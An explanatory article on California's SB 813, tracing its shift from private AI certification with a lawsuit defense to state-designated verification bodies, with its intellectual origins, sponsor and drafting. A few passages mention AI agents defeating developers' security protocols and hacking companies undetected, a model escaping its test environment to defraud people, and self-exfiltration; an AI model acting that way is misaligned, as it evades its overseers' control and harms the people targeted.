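# California SB 813 and independent verification organizations for AI

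## The bill in brief and the law around it

Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) is a California law about independent verification organizations, which are private or nonprofit bodies that the state recognizes as competent to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The March 2025 version of the bill was bolder. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a developer could have defended against an injury lawsuit by showing that its product was certified when the injury happened. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's April 2025 hearing, calls this an "immunity shield."

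Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different text on September 9, 2026. It instructs the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to write criteria for designating verification organizations, which no AI company has to hire. It no longer includes a role for the Attorney General, certification of AI products or a defense to lawsuits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The signed text, available on the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, gives GovOps until January 1, 2028 to finish the criteria. Newsom has since moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

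### Audits, evaluations and certifications

People in the California debate often use "audit" for any outside review of an AI system. The differences between kinds of review matter here because the 2025 bill was about certification and the signed law is not.

An audit compares what an organization does with what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. Suppose a company has promised that, before releasing each new model, it will test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. An auditor, who might never use the model, would ask for the test records, interview the people who ran the tests, and check that someone with the authority to stop the release read the results first.

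A technical evaluation measures the AI system itself. In 2020 Twitter introduced a tool that cropped photographs around faces, and users noticed that it favored white faces over Black faces and women over men. Twitter later confirmed the pattern, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 2026 hearing. Users could find the fault with photographs, without knowing anything about Twitter's internal procedures.

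A certification is a formal finding that a product or organization meets a fixed set of requirements, so that other people can rely on the finding without repeating the assessment. For example, a shopper can trust a safety laboratory's mark on a toaster without knowing anything about the tests.

A good result on one of these guarantees little about the others. A company may pass an audit by following its own policy, even if that policy is weak. An evaluation may find a dangerous capability in a model whose developer kept perfect records. A certificate means little if the requirements for getting it are weak.

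Testing from the outside also has limits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts a calculator, whose sums anyone can check, with an algorithm that assesses college applications. An outsider who sees only the algorithm's decisions has almost no way to tell how much the essay and the grades each counted. This is one reason several California audit proposals included a right of access to the developer's internal materials.

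Official usage is looser than these definitions. In discussing auditing, the committee's staff describe a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts which offenders will commit further crimes. ProPublica found that the program rated Black people as more likely to reoffend than white people, even after controlling for prior crimes, age and gender. That was an evaluation, because the reporters tested the program's scores and not its vendor's controls. Newsom's executive order describes the signed law as a framework for "certifying" verification organizations, but the statute's term is "designation." The difference matters because the state will recognize the verifier but will not vouch for any AI system. SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit, though a reader could conclude otherwise from the CBS News headline *California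 adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Negligence and product liability

The 2025 bill would have given certified developers an advantage in court, so its critics and defenders argued mostly about tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

Many such suits rest on negligence. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes each person responsible for injuries that they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, except so far as the injured party brought the injury on themselves. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Imagine a pharmacy chain that offers its customers a chatbot, and a chatbot that tells one customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. If the customer sues the company that developed the chatbot, the four elements look like this:

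- **Duty:** the developer owed reasonable care to people whom its product could foreseeably injure.
- **Breach:** the developer fell short of that care, for instance by never testing the chatbot on questions about doses.
- **Causation:** the customer took the double dose because of the answer, and the double dose caused the injury.
- **Harm:** the customer suffered a real injury and not merely a fright.

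Breach is likely to be the hardest of these elements to argue about in an AI case. A court can ask what a careful driver or surgeon would have done because drivers and surgeons have long-established habits of care. Chatbot developers have far fewer, and their products change every few months. A certificate from a state-recognized body would bear directly on breach, which is much of the reason it appeals to developers and worries plaintiffs' lawyers.

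Strict product liability, by contrast, depends on the condition of the product rather than the conduct of its maker. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) that a manufacturer that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The defect may be in the manufacture of a single item, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. The pharmacy's customer would argue that the chatbot's design was defective, and the developer could not defeat the claim just by proving that it had tested diligently. Whether a chatbot counts as a "product" for this purpose is contested, so a careful plaintiff would also plead negligence.

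Under ordinary legal principles, proof of care helps a defendant much more against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim. The defense in the March 2025 text applied to both, covering any claim for personal injury or property damage from a certified product except claims of intentional misconduct.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, liability gives injured people some recourse, and the risk of it pushes everyone else to act reasonably. Both reasons for liability apply to AI developers, though the second depends on developers having some idea of what a court will later count as reasonable.

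### California's earlier attempts to require AI audits

Before SB 813, the Legislature passed another AI safety bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures, including being able to shut a model down and undergoing a yearly outside audit. Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

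Newsom also convened a group of AI researchers that year, which published its report in June 2025. McNerney describes independent third-party evaluation, the subject of SB 813, as one of the group's primary recommendations. The report shaped the next attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in 2026. It applies to large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced and costly ones. Each developer must write a safety framework that describes how it handles specified high-risk situations, publish the framework on its website, and comply with it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents.

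The developer writes its own framework, and SB 53 does not require it to let an independent auditor check whether it follows that framework. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required such audits.

The sponsor of a California bill is the outside organization that proposes it and campaigns for it, while the author is the legislator who carries it. Fathom sponsored SB 813. A policy committee is a group of legislators who specialize in a subject and decide whether bills on that subject should go forward, usually with the help of a written staff analysis. An appropriations committee places bills that would cost the state more than a set amount on a holding list called the suspense file. It then decides the whole batch at a single hearing, where it can block a bill without a public explanation. SB 813 passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 10–0 in April 2025 and the Senate Appropriations Committee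 5–2 in January 2026, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

Other bills survived this process only after losing their audit requirements. The Assembly privacy committee's staff compiled a record of these changes in July 2026, and four bills from 2025 are clear examples.

| Bill | Subject | Audit duty in an earlier version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year to assess compliance with their own safety protocol; the results go to the Attorney General | Became law without the audit duty |
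| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Operators submit to regular independent audits and publish a summary | Became law without the audit duty |
| SB 503 | Biased AI in health care | Developers submit their systems to independent auditors and publish a summary | Lost the audit duty; awaited an Assembly floor vote in July 2026 |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | Developers engage independent auditors regularly and hand over all the documents an audit needs | Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 |

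Staff concluded that California had not yet enacted any bill requiring independent AI audits. That finding covers the period through July 2026, when two more chatbot bills with annual audits, AB 2023 and SB 1119, were still moving through the Legislature.

The committee's staff found a possible reason this kept happening in a letter from four business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups were opposing AB 1405, now the companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors. They described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent." They wrote that it had no comprehensive standards for conducting audits, no robust rules for auditors' professional conduct, and too few resources for audits this complex. They wanted auditors to have credentials, a duty of confidentiality, and consequences for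 doing the job badly.

Staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and with what safeguards for independence. This is a fair reading of the letter, and it turns the industry's objection into an argument for SB 813 and AB 1405. It is a weaker explanation of why legislators dropped audit duties from the five bills, because the letter concerned only one of them and staff offer no evidence from the negotiations over the other four. Legislators may have dropped the duties because audits cost money, or because companies lobbied against any outside scrutiny, whatever its quality. The committee was not neutral either, since its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was the author of AB 1405.

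In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Illinois bill directed auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," even though the California business groups had complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. So it is politically possible to mandate audits before an AI auditing profession is established, as Illinois did. California chose instead to settle who is qualified to do the audits and, for now, to leave demand for them to the market.

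That choice already looks provisional. On September 18, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued the executive order that moved up the GovOps deadline. He also asked the agency for advice on requiring large developers to host designated verification organizations inside their labs, on independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. As Jeanne Kuang (2026) pointed out in the CalMatters article *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the kill switch came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order refers to incidents since that veto in which AI agents defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months.

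The advice, which came back in November, was that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). McNerney has proposed legislation to mandate safety evaluations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for such laws before they pass. The decision will probably fall to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants independent verification written into law.

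## Where the idea came from and the sponsor's case for it

In December 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government, policy and computer science, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, released a first version of the idea that the state should license private bodies to oversee AI. They called it "regulatory markets." Dean Ball, a policy researcher, later proposed protection from lawsuits as the incentive for companies to take part. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, brought a version of the combined proposal to the California Legislature.

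### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two problems. Governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Companies and private standards bodies have the technical skill, but voters cannot hold them to account, and many of the decisions are about values. In 2021, for instance, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report that offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, although outside AI, judges, juries and specialized regulators decide what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a license that barred them from sharing copies.

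Their proposal divides the work between government and private regulators:

1. The government decides what result it wants. For self-driving cars, that might be a maximum accident rate, or a principle such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for licenses. Each must show that its methods achieve the result.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. A company can choose among regulators and can switch.
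4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. It may also build technology for the job, such as software that searches a car fleet's data for risky behavior.
5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark expect licensed regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how much safety they deliver, because every regulator has to achieve the result the government sets. This works only if the government can measure that result, as it can by counting car crashes. Officials can't count the biological attacks that an AI model might have enabled but didn't.

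Hadfield and Clark work through that harder case. A licensing agency of experts would assess companies that do "red teaming," which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The experts would ask whether a company's testing justifies high confidence that a model will not help terrorists produce certain toxins, and would decide what "high confidence" means as the science develops. This seems sensible, but it requires a public body that can judge the latest testing methods, and government's shortage of such expertise was one reason for the proposal. The best reply is that the state would need fewer experts, because they would judge a handful of regulators and not every AI company.

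AI companies spend billions on making models more capable. Hadfield and Clark want the market to attract investment in checking those models by letting people make money from inventing better ways to do it. They also expect private regulators to work across borders. One regulator could hold licenses from several governments, so an AI company it regulates could sell in all of those places without the governments agreeing on a single set of rules.

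The earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), is franker than most later advocacy about how this can go wrong. It examines four existing mixtures of public and private regulation. The credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX before its crashes are warnings. Private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom are more hopeful examples. The paper also suggests that voluntary industry efforts could come first, as a step toward government oversight. Every version of SB 813 described so far is closer to that first step than to the full model, because none required companies to hire a verification organization.

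### Ball's bargain with developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) replaced the requirement to take part with an incentive. It proposed that a legislature set up a commission to license private governance bodies. Each body would publish technical standards and carry out yearly audits of the developers that chose to join. In exchange for joining, a developer that met the conditions would get a safe harbor, which would protect it from tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

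The protection has limits. If a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could not sue the developer in tort, but they could if the model escaped from the developer's own test environment and started defrauding people by itself. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would also lose the protection, and civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

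To guard against lenient private bodies, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of any body it found negligent. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection at once, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even a cheaper one. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it for that reason, particularly if most of the industry had signed up with the same body.

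Ball defends the safe harbor by comparing AI with other basic technologies. A fraud victim, for example, cannot sue the phone company whose lines the swindler used. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water confers human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone later does with that intelligence. He also thinks courts handle liability badly. He cites estimates that only about half of the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 percent in the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even though someone else may be more at fault.

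The comparison to a phone company is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse to write the script for a fraudulent call, while a telephone line has no way to block the call. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and he says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for them. He would answer that a private body should decide how much safeguarding is enough before anyone gets hurt, rather than leaving a jury to decide afterward.

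Ball was willing to offer developers weaker legal protection. The safe harbor could apply only up to a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Or it could be replaced by a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless contrary evidence rebuts that conclusion. He expected that some developers might then decline to join.

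The two proposals differ most in who decides what "safe" means. Under regulatory markets, a government sets the goal and companies have to meet it. Under Ball's plan, private bodies write the standards, the commission mainly checks that those bodies are competent and independent, and companies may choose not to participate. Lawmakers could add specific targets later, once there is data on real harms. Ball's plan therefore addresses the government's lack of technical skill much more than the public's lack of control.

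The March 2025 bill kept Ball's opt-in structure but offered developers more legal protection than he had proposed. Its legal defense excluded only claims of intentional misconduct, so even a grossly negligent developer could have used it. Some criticism of this defense therefore does not apply to Ball's paper.

### Fathom and its route to the bill

Fathom announced its launch in July 2024, with $25 million in funding and three founders (Fathom, 2024). Blake Pierson, the first chief executive, was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Andrew Freedman had implemented Colorado's cannabis regulations and been a partner at a government affairs firm. Julie Crabill had worked in communications. By 2026 Freedman was chief executive and Bri Treece, whom Fathom also calls a co-founder, was president.

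Fathom says on its website's *Approach* page that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers. Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a summary of Fathom's tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $12.1 million, nearly all of it from contributions, and spending of $5.8 million. Fathom's grants included $1 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for its AI program. Any lobbying goes through a separate organization, Meridian Governance, and Fathom reported none for 2024. Neither page names the donors, and the ban on corporate donations would still allow gifts from people who made fortunes investing in AI companies.

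Fathom began with polling, which it designed with advice from Molly Murphy, a Democratic pollster, and Patrick Ruffini, a Republican one. Sixty-six percent of voters agreed that the federal government "has a role to play in developing guardrails and protections" on AI. But 57 percent did not trust it to govern AI properly, and voters split 50–47 on whether AI companies could develop the right guardrails. The most popular option was a "public-private coalition," which 65 percent of likely voters said they would trust. Fathom's launch announcement gives these results without a sample size.

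The 65 percent figure became part of the case for SB 813, but it supports less than Fathom needs. Freedman, in *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, describes the coalition in the question as one of AI companies, scholars and policy experts, which sounds like a committee representing all sides. The bill proposed private certifiers that were supposed to be independent of the AI industry and whose approval would help a company in court. A voter could easily like one and dislike the other.

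In January 2025 Fathom held the Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only meeting in Virginia of more than 180 people from business, government, universities and nonprofits. According to Freedman, participants worried that rules written for today's models would soon be outdated, and they wanted a system that could correct its own mistakes. This led Fathom to the idea of regulatory markets. Several advisers then recommended starting with tort law, because every state has it and because it already deals with physical injury and property damage, two of the most pressing near-term concerns about AI.

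The result was the multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), the 2025 bill's name for a private body that would certify AI systems. The reward for certification was an affirmative defense (a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it) available only for AI products. Freedman describes the use of tort law as a cautious choice that avoided a new liability regime made for AI, but a defense specific to AI was a bigger change than that description suggests.

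Fathom (2025) published its comments to Newsom's group of AI researchers on April 1, six days after the date of the bill's MRO text. Fathom told the researchers that California should look for six qualities in any AI policy:

- expertise in the subject
- a path to national standards without waiting for Congress
- the ability to work internationally
- adaptability
- burdens in proportion to a company's stage of growth
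- clear liability rules for industries that want to adopt AI

It then explained how MROs would meet all six criteria. The criteria are reasonable, but Fathom published them after it had sponsored the bill, so its finding that MROs meet them all is not much evidence for MROs.

### What Hadfield and Ball did for Fathom and the bill

In January 2025, before the bill took its MRO form, Fathom named Ball one of its first fellows and gave him the task of developing frameworks for private governance (Fathom, 2025). His paper came out in April, after the bill. It lists the fellowship under his name, and in it he thanks Pierson, Freedman and Treece and credits Hadfield and Clark as among his largest sources of inspiration. He later took a break from the fellowship and, according to Fathom, rejoined soon after he returned to the private sector.

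Hadfield's connection to Fathom grew closer over time. Fathom credited the paper she wrote with Clark in its April 2025 comments. She and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both reviewed the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's group produced, and Fathom now lists both of them as affiliates. Fathom's home page, *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, names her as a senior advisor, and Fathom reports her appointment to a group of AI experts in California.

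Hadfield and Ball both praised the bill in Senator Jerry McNerney's announcement, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield called the model "particularly thoughtful and effective." Ball said that asking today's policymakers to design a system for advanced AI was like asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven sonata. The announcement identifies Ball as a research fellow at George Mason University but should also have disclosed that he was a fellow at the organization sponsoring the bill. Hadfield and Ball supplied the bill's main ideas and argued for it in public, but none of these documents names either of them as a drafter.

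Clark has no listed role at Fathom. He later co-founded Anthropic, and Ball notes that his proposal would cover the company.

### The argument for the bill

Supporters first argue that AI laws go out of date quickly. Several laws and bills apply only to models above some technical threshold. According to Ball, many of those thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed their abilities to extra training after the main training run, even though these models were plainly at the frontier. A legislature has to pass another law to fix such a mistake, while a private body can revise its standard. After the Legislature passed the much-changed bill in 2026, Freedman made the same point in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, praising the approach for keeping pace "instead of freezing a single test into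 law."

A new state agency could revise its rules faster than the Legislature can, but it would have to compete with the companies that build frontier models to hire people who understand them. Hadfield and Clark doubt hiring them would be enough. They think public agencies are badly placed to invent technology because they cannot take the financial risks that invention involves. A private body could raise money, try an unusual method of testing, and lose its clients to a rival if the method proved slow or expensive.

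Leaving AI to the courts has drawbacks too, because a court cannot set a standard until someone has been hurt and has sued. Most suits end in dismissal or a settlement, which gives the next developer no guidance. Fathom argued that an MRO could have experts define the standard of care in advance. Both the developer and a hospital or bank that wanted to use its product would then know what the standard required.

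The legal reward gives companies a reason to join a voluntary system. Protection from lawsuits costs the state little money and is worth a great deal to a developer. In return, the public would get outside scrutiny. Legislators were dropping audit duties from other AI bills in the same period, so supporters could reasonably think that without voluntary audits there would be none.

Fathom also hoped that state law would lead to national standards. Courts in other states might look to the standard of care that California's certifiers used, and other legislatures could recognize the same certifiers. After SB 813 stalled in 2025, Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that Fathom would try again in California and elsewhere. Legislators later introduced bills in Ohio and Virginia.

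I agree that statutes age badly, but I am less convinced that private bodies, which can revise their standards quickly, will revise them in the right direction. Fathom told the governor's group that competitors might undercut an MRO with burdensome standards, and presented this as an advantage. Opponents warned that the same competition could lead to a race to the bottom.

Fathom's account of the model has since moved back toward Hadfield and Clark. In 2025 the MROs were to develop the best practices and also certify companies against them. In Fathom's later article on independent verification organizations (IVOs), *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the safety outcomes and private bodies verify that they are met, so nobody both writes the standard and does the testing. This improves on the 2025 version because it gives elected officials a say in what the tests are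 for.

### The letter from 21 supporters

Fathom also organized the bill's most visible endorsement, a letter to lawmakers dated April 17 with 21 signatures (Fathom, 2025). The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig; and Hadfield. They wrote that they might disagree about AI policy in general but agreed that SB 813 was the "most responsive, well-designed model yet." They stressed that the system was voluntary and that the safety standards would be public.

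Some of this agreement was surprising. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had been an early and outspoken critic of the vetoed SB 1047, according to Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was also favorable, though it warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge compliance.

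Some of the 21 signers had ties to the sponsor, Fathom. Four of them (Gregory Allen, Andrew Hickl, Steve Omohundro and S. Craig Watkins) were on its list of advisers and researchers at its launch, and eight signers are on its current list of affiliates. These ties don't make the signers wrong, and people often advise organizations because they already agree with them. But the letter is better evidence that serious AI researchers found the idea promising than that 21 people reached the same view independently. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals as supporters.

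### Precedents in other industries

The signers said the bill rested on "proven regulatory models" but didn't name any. Freedman gives two examples. In 1883 the American railroads replaced at least 144 local times with a few standard zones, 35 years before Congress wrote the zones into law. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a community of network designers, operators and vendors, has developed many of the technical rules that let computers communicate online.

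Three other schemes make useful comparisons. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes accounting rules for American companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary frameworks for managing AI and cybersecurity risks. LEED is a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings.

| Example | Who sets the standard | Who checks compliance | Protection from lawsuits |
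|---|---|---|---|
| Railway time | The railroads, by agreement | No separate body | None |
| IETF | Participants, by rough consensus | No certifier; products have to work together | None |
| FASB | FASB | Outside auditors | None automatically; compliance can be evidence of good faith |
| NIST frameworks | NIST | NIST does not certify users | None from NIST; some state laws reward compliance |
| LEED | U.S. Green Building Council | An affiliated certification body | None |

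Railway time and the IETF show that private groups can write good standards, but AI safety is a harder kind of problem. A railroad that kept its own time would have confused its passengers, so each company gained by following the common rule. A developer that skips an expensive safety test, however, may save money while someone else bears the risk. Hadfield and Clark also point out that few people outside the industry cared which screw thread became standard in the early days of engineering standards, whereas AI standards involve choices on which the public disagrees.

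LEED is the closest match for certification, since related organizations write the standard and certify buildings against it. The reward for certification is mostly reputational. FASB writes accounting standards but leaves others to check compliance, and following accounting standards does not guarantee protection in court. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of accountants despite expert testimony that they had followed accepted standards. The court treated such compliance as persuasive evidence but not conclusive. Even a private standard-setter needs oversight. Hadfield and Clark cite research in which industry groups supplied 60 to 65 percent of the responses to FASB's discussion papers and drafts.

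The best precedent for the legal reward is a 2018 Ohio law. It gives a business an affirmative defense to certain tort claims over data breaches if its cybersecurity program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The business has to prove in court that it conformed, whereas under the March 2025 version of SB 813 the certificate itself would have been enough. None of these examples combines private standards, private certification and a defense that follows from certification alone, so calling the combination "proven" was an overstatement.

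### Did Fathom want to be a certifier?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO." They also reported that Fathom expected only a handful of organizations, including itself, to be likely to qualify. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill, including Tech Equity, doubted that anyone in the country, except perhaps the sponsor, could meet the requirements.

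If staff were right, Fathom was asking the state to create a valuable license that Fathom itself hoped to hold, in a market with few competitors. A nonprofit can have good reasons for wanting this, such as having thought hard about the job and doubting that anyone else would do it well. But legislators needed to know about Fathom's interest, because a sponsor that hopes to be licensed gains from criteria that suit its own strengths.

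Fathom's more recent descriptions of its work suggest a supporting role. Fathom says it is working with evaluation providers and organizations that would want their services to build the capacity the system needs. Its staff includes a vice president of AI assurance provider services and a director of member services. A later California Legislature analysis, of a version of the bill that used the term IVO, describes Fathom only as the bill's sponsor. Fathom has not said on its website whether it plans to seek designation.

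## The 2025 bill: approved plans, certification and revocation

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26, McNerney replaced that text with the scheme for multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) is short, and much of it concerns the plan that each prospective MRO would have to file with the Attorney General.

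Suppose a nonprofit run by doctors and software engineers wants to certify medical chatbots, including the pharmacy chatbot that told a customer to take a double dose.

### The plan

Under the March text, any entity could apply to become an MRO. The text did not require MROs to be nonprofits or to make their safety standards public, although Senator Jerry McNerney's announcement described them as nonprofits with public standards.

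Every plan needed ten elements, which fall into four groups:

- Three concerned how the applicant would examine AI products. It had to describe how it would audit them to verify that developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. It had to explain its approach to certain high-impact risks. It also had to state whether it would use security vendors (outside firms that test AI systems for weaknesses), and how it would train and certify them.
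- Two concerned how it would hear about problems. Developers would have to disclose to it the risks they had detected, their incident reports and their efforts to reduce the risks. Certified developers would also have to protect whistleblowers.
- Two concerned the life of a certificate. The plan had to cover its scope and duration, including the technical thresholds at which an updated product would need a new one, and what would happen if a certified product stopped complying.
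- Three concerned what it would tell other people. The applicant had to explain how it would collect data for public reporting while protecting trade secrets and avoiding antitrust problems, how it would report the risks and benefits to society that its audits revealed, and how it would deal with federal authorities and those of other states.

The high-impact risks named in the bill were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; "malign persuasion"; and the autonomy and exfiltration of AI models. The bill did not define any of these terms. People who work on AI safety generally use "autonomy" for a model's ability to act without human direction. "Exfiltration" means a copy of the model leaves its developer's control, whether someone steals it or the model transfers itself.

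This list suits the developer of a frontier model. The bill allowed applicants to tailor their plans to one segment of the AI market but still required them to cover the whole list. To certify chatbots that answer questions about medication, the nonprofit would have had to explain its approach to nuclear threats. The January 2026 version fixed this by requiring applicants to address only risks within their own expertise.

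Seven of the ten elements called for the applicant's "approach" to something. That wording left room for new testing methods, which was the reason for using private bodies. It also allowed plans that stated good intentions but few specifics, so the bill relied heavily on the Attorney General's ability to tell a serious plan from a vague one.

### The Attorney General's decision

The Attorney General had to determine whether a plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk" from the products that the applicant would certify, by considering:

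- the applicant's personnel and their qualifications
- the quality of the plan, including the "viability and rigor" of the applicant's evaluation methods and the adequacy of its plan to develop measurable standards
- the applicant's independence from the AI industry
- whether the applicant served a particular segment of that industry

None of these was a minimum requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that the bill set no threshold for independence and gave no specific factors for judging it. The Attorney General would have had to decide without guidance whether the nonprofit was independent enough if a chatbot company's former engineer sat on its board, or if chatbot companies supplied half its budget. The bill also did not specify whether serving a single market segment counted for or against an applicant.

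The Attorney General was to judge an applicant's plan to develop measurable standards, so the standards themselves might not exist yet. After designation, the MRO could write them without further approval. It was therefore possible that no public official would ever approve the rules for certifying a chatbot, even though the certificate would be a defense in court.

The Attorney General could not modify a plan, which the committee's staff thought limited the office "to a certain extent." The ban may have been meant to stop an elected official from rewriting technical methods for political reasons. The Attorney General could still have rejected the nonprofit's plan, explained what was wrong with it and waited for a better one.

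Waiting might have been difficult, however, because the bill said the Attorney General "shall designate one or more MROs." Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, read this literally, as a duty to designate somebody even if no applicant met the requirements. But the bill set no deadline, and it required the Attorney General to determine whether each plan was good enough, which would be pointless if the answer always had to be yes. A patient Attorney General could probably have waited, but having only a handful of likely applicants would have created pressure to accept a mediocre plan.

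The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, argued that whoever approves these bodies should have technical expertise, and that the Attorney General's office was therefore the wrong choice. This objection is hard to answer, because lawyers in that office could check a board member's finances but would have needed outside help to judge whether a test for biological risks was any good, and the bill did not provide for such help.

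A designation lasted three years, after which the MRO could apply for a new one. Committee staff noticed that an MRO with a plan tailored to one market segment could still certify products outside that segment. For example, a nonprofit approved for its medical expertise could have certified software for self-driving trucks. The Attorney General might have argued that the nonprofit was no longer following its plan, but limiting each designation to the segment covered by the plan would have avoided the dispute.

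### Certification, reports and self-audits

Once designated, an MRO had to carry out its plan. It would certify that developers and security vendors were exercising heightened care and complying with best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. It also had to decertify any AI model or application that did not meet its requirements. But the MRO wrote those requirements and decided whether a product met them, and it might not want to lose a paying client.

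A certificate's value would often have depended on the thresholds for renewing it. Suppose the nonprofit's plan requires a new certificate only when a developer retrains the model underneath a chatbot. If the pharmacy chain then rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions for answering customers, perhaps to make it sound more confident, the old certificate still applies, even though the chatbot may now answer questions about doses differently. A stricter threshold would catch this change but might require a new assessment every week. The bill left the choice of threshold to each MRO.

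Each MRO also had to send an annual report to the Legislature and the Attorney General on six topics:

1. The capabilities of AI models, in aggregate, with the risks and benefits to society that the MRO had observed or thought possible.
2. Whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate for those risks.
3. The certifications of developers and security vendors.
4. The aggregated results of its certification assessments.
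5. The remedies it had prescribed, and whether the developer or vendor had complied.
6. Any further risks besides personal injury and property damage, and whether existing safeguards were adequate for them.

Legislators might have found these reports more useful than the certificates. An MRO would have seen test results and incident reports that companies do not normally publish, and it would have had to discuss harms, such as discrimination, that its certificates did not address. But the reports would have aggregated much of this information, and the bill did not require an MRO to name products that failed its tests, so legislators could have learned, for example, that a fifth of medical chatbots gave unsafe answers about doses without learning which ones.

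The bill required MROs to keep documents related to their work for ten years. Those documents would have helped anyone who later needed to work out why a product had passed, although the bill gave the Attorney General no express right to inspect them.

The bill relied on annual audits to check MROs' independence from the AI industry. The audits would cover the board's composition, the resources available to carry out the plan, the sources of funding, and the role of civil society representatives in evaluation and reporting. The committee's staff noted a weakness: each MRO would audit itself and send the findings to the Attorney General. The bill also carelessly imposed the annual audit on "an applicant," a term that would not naturally describe an MRO in the second year of its designation.

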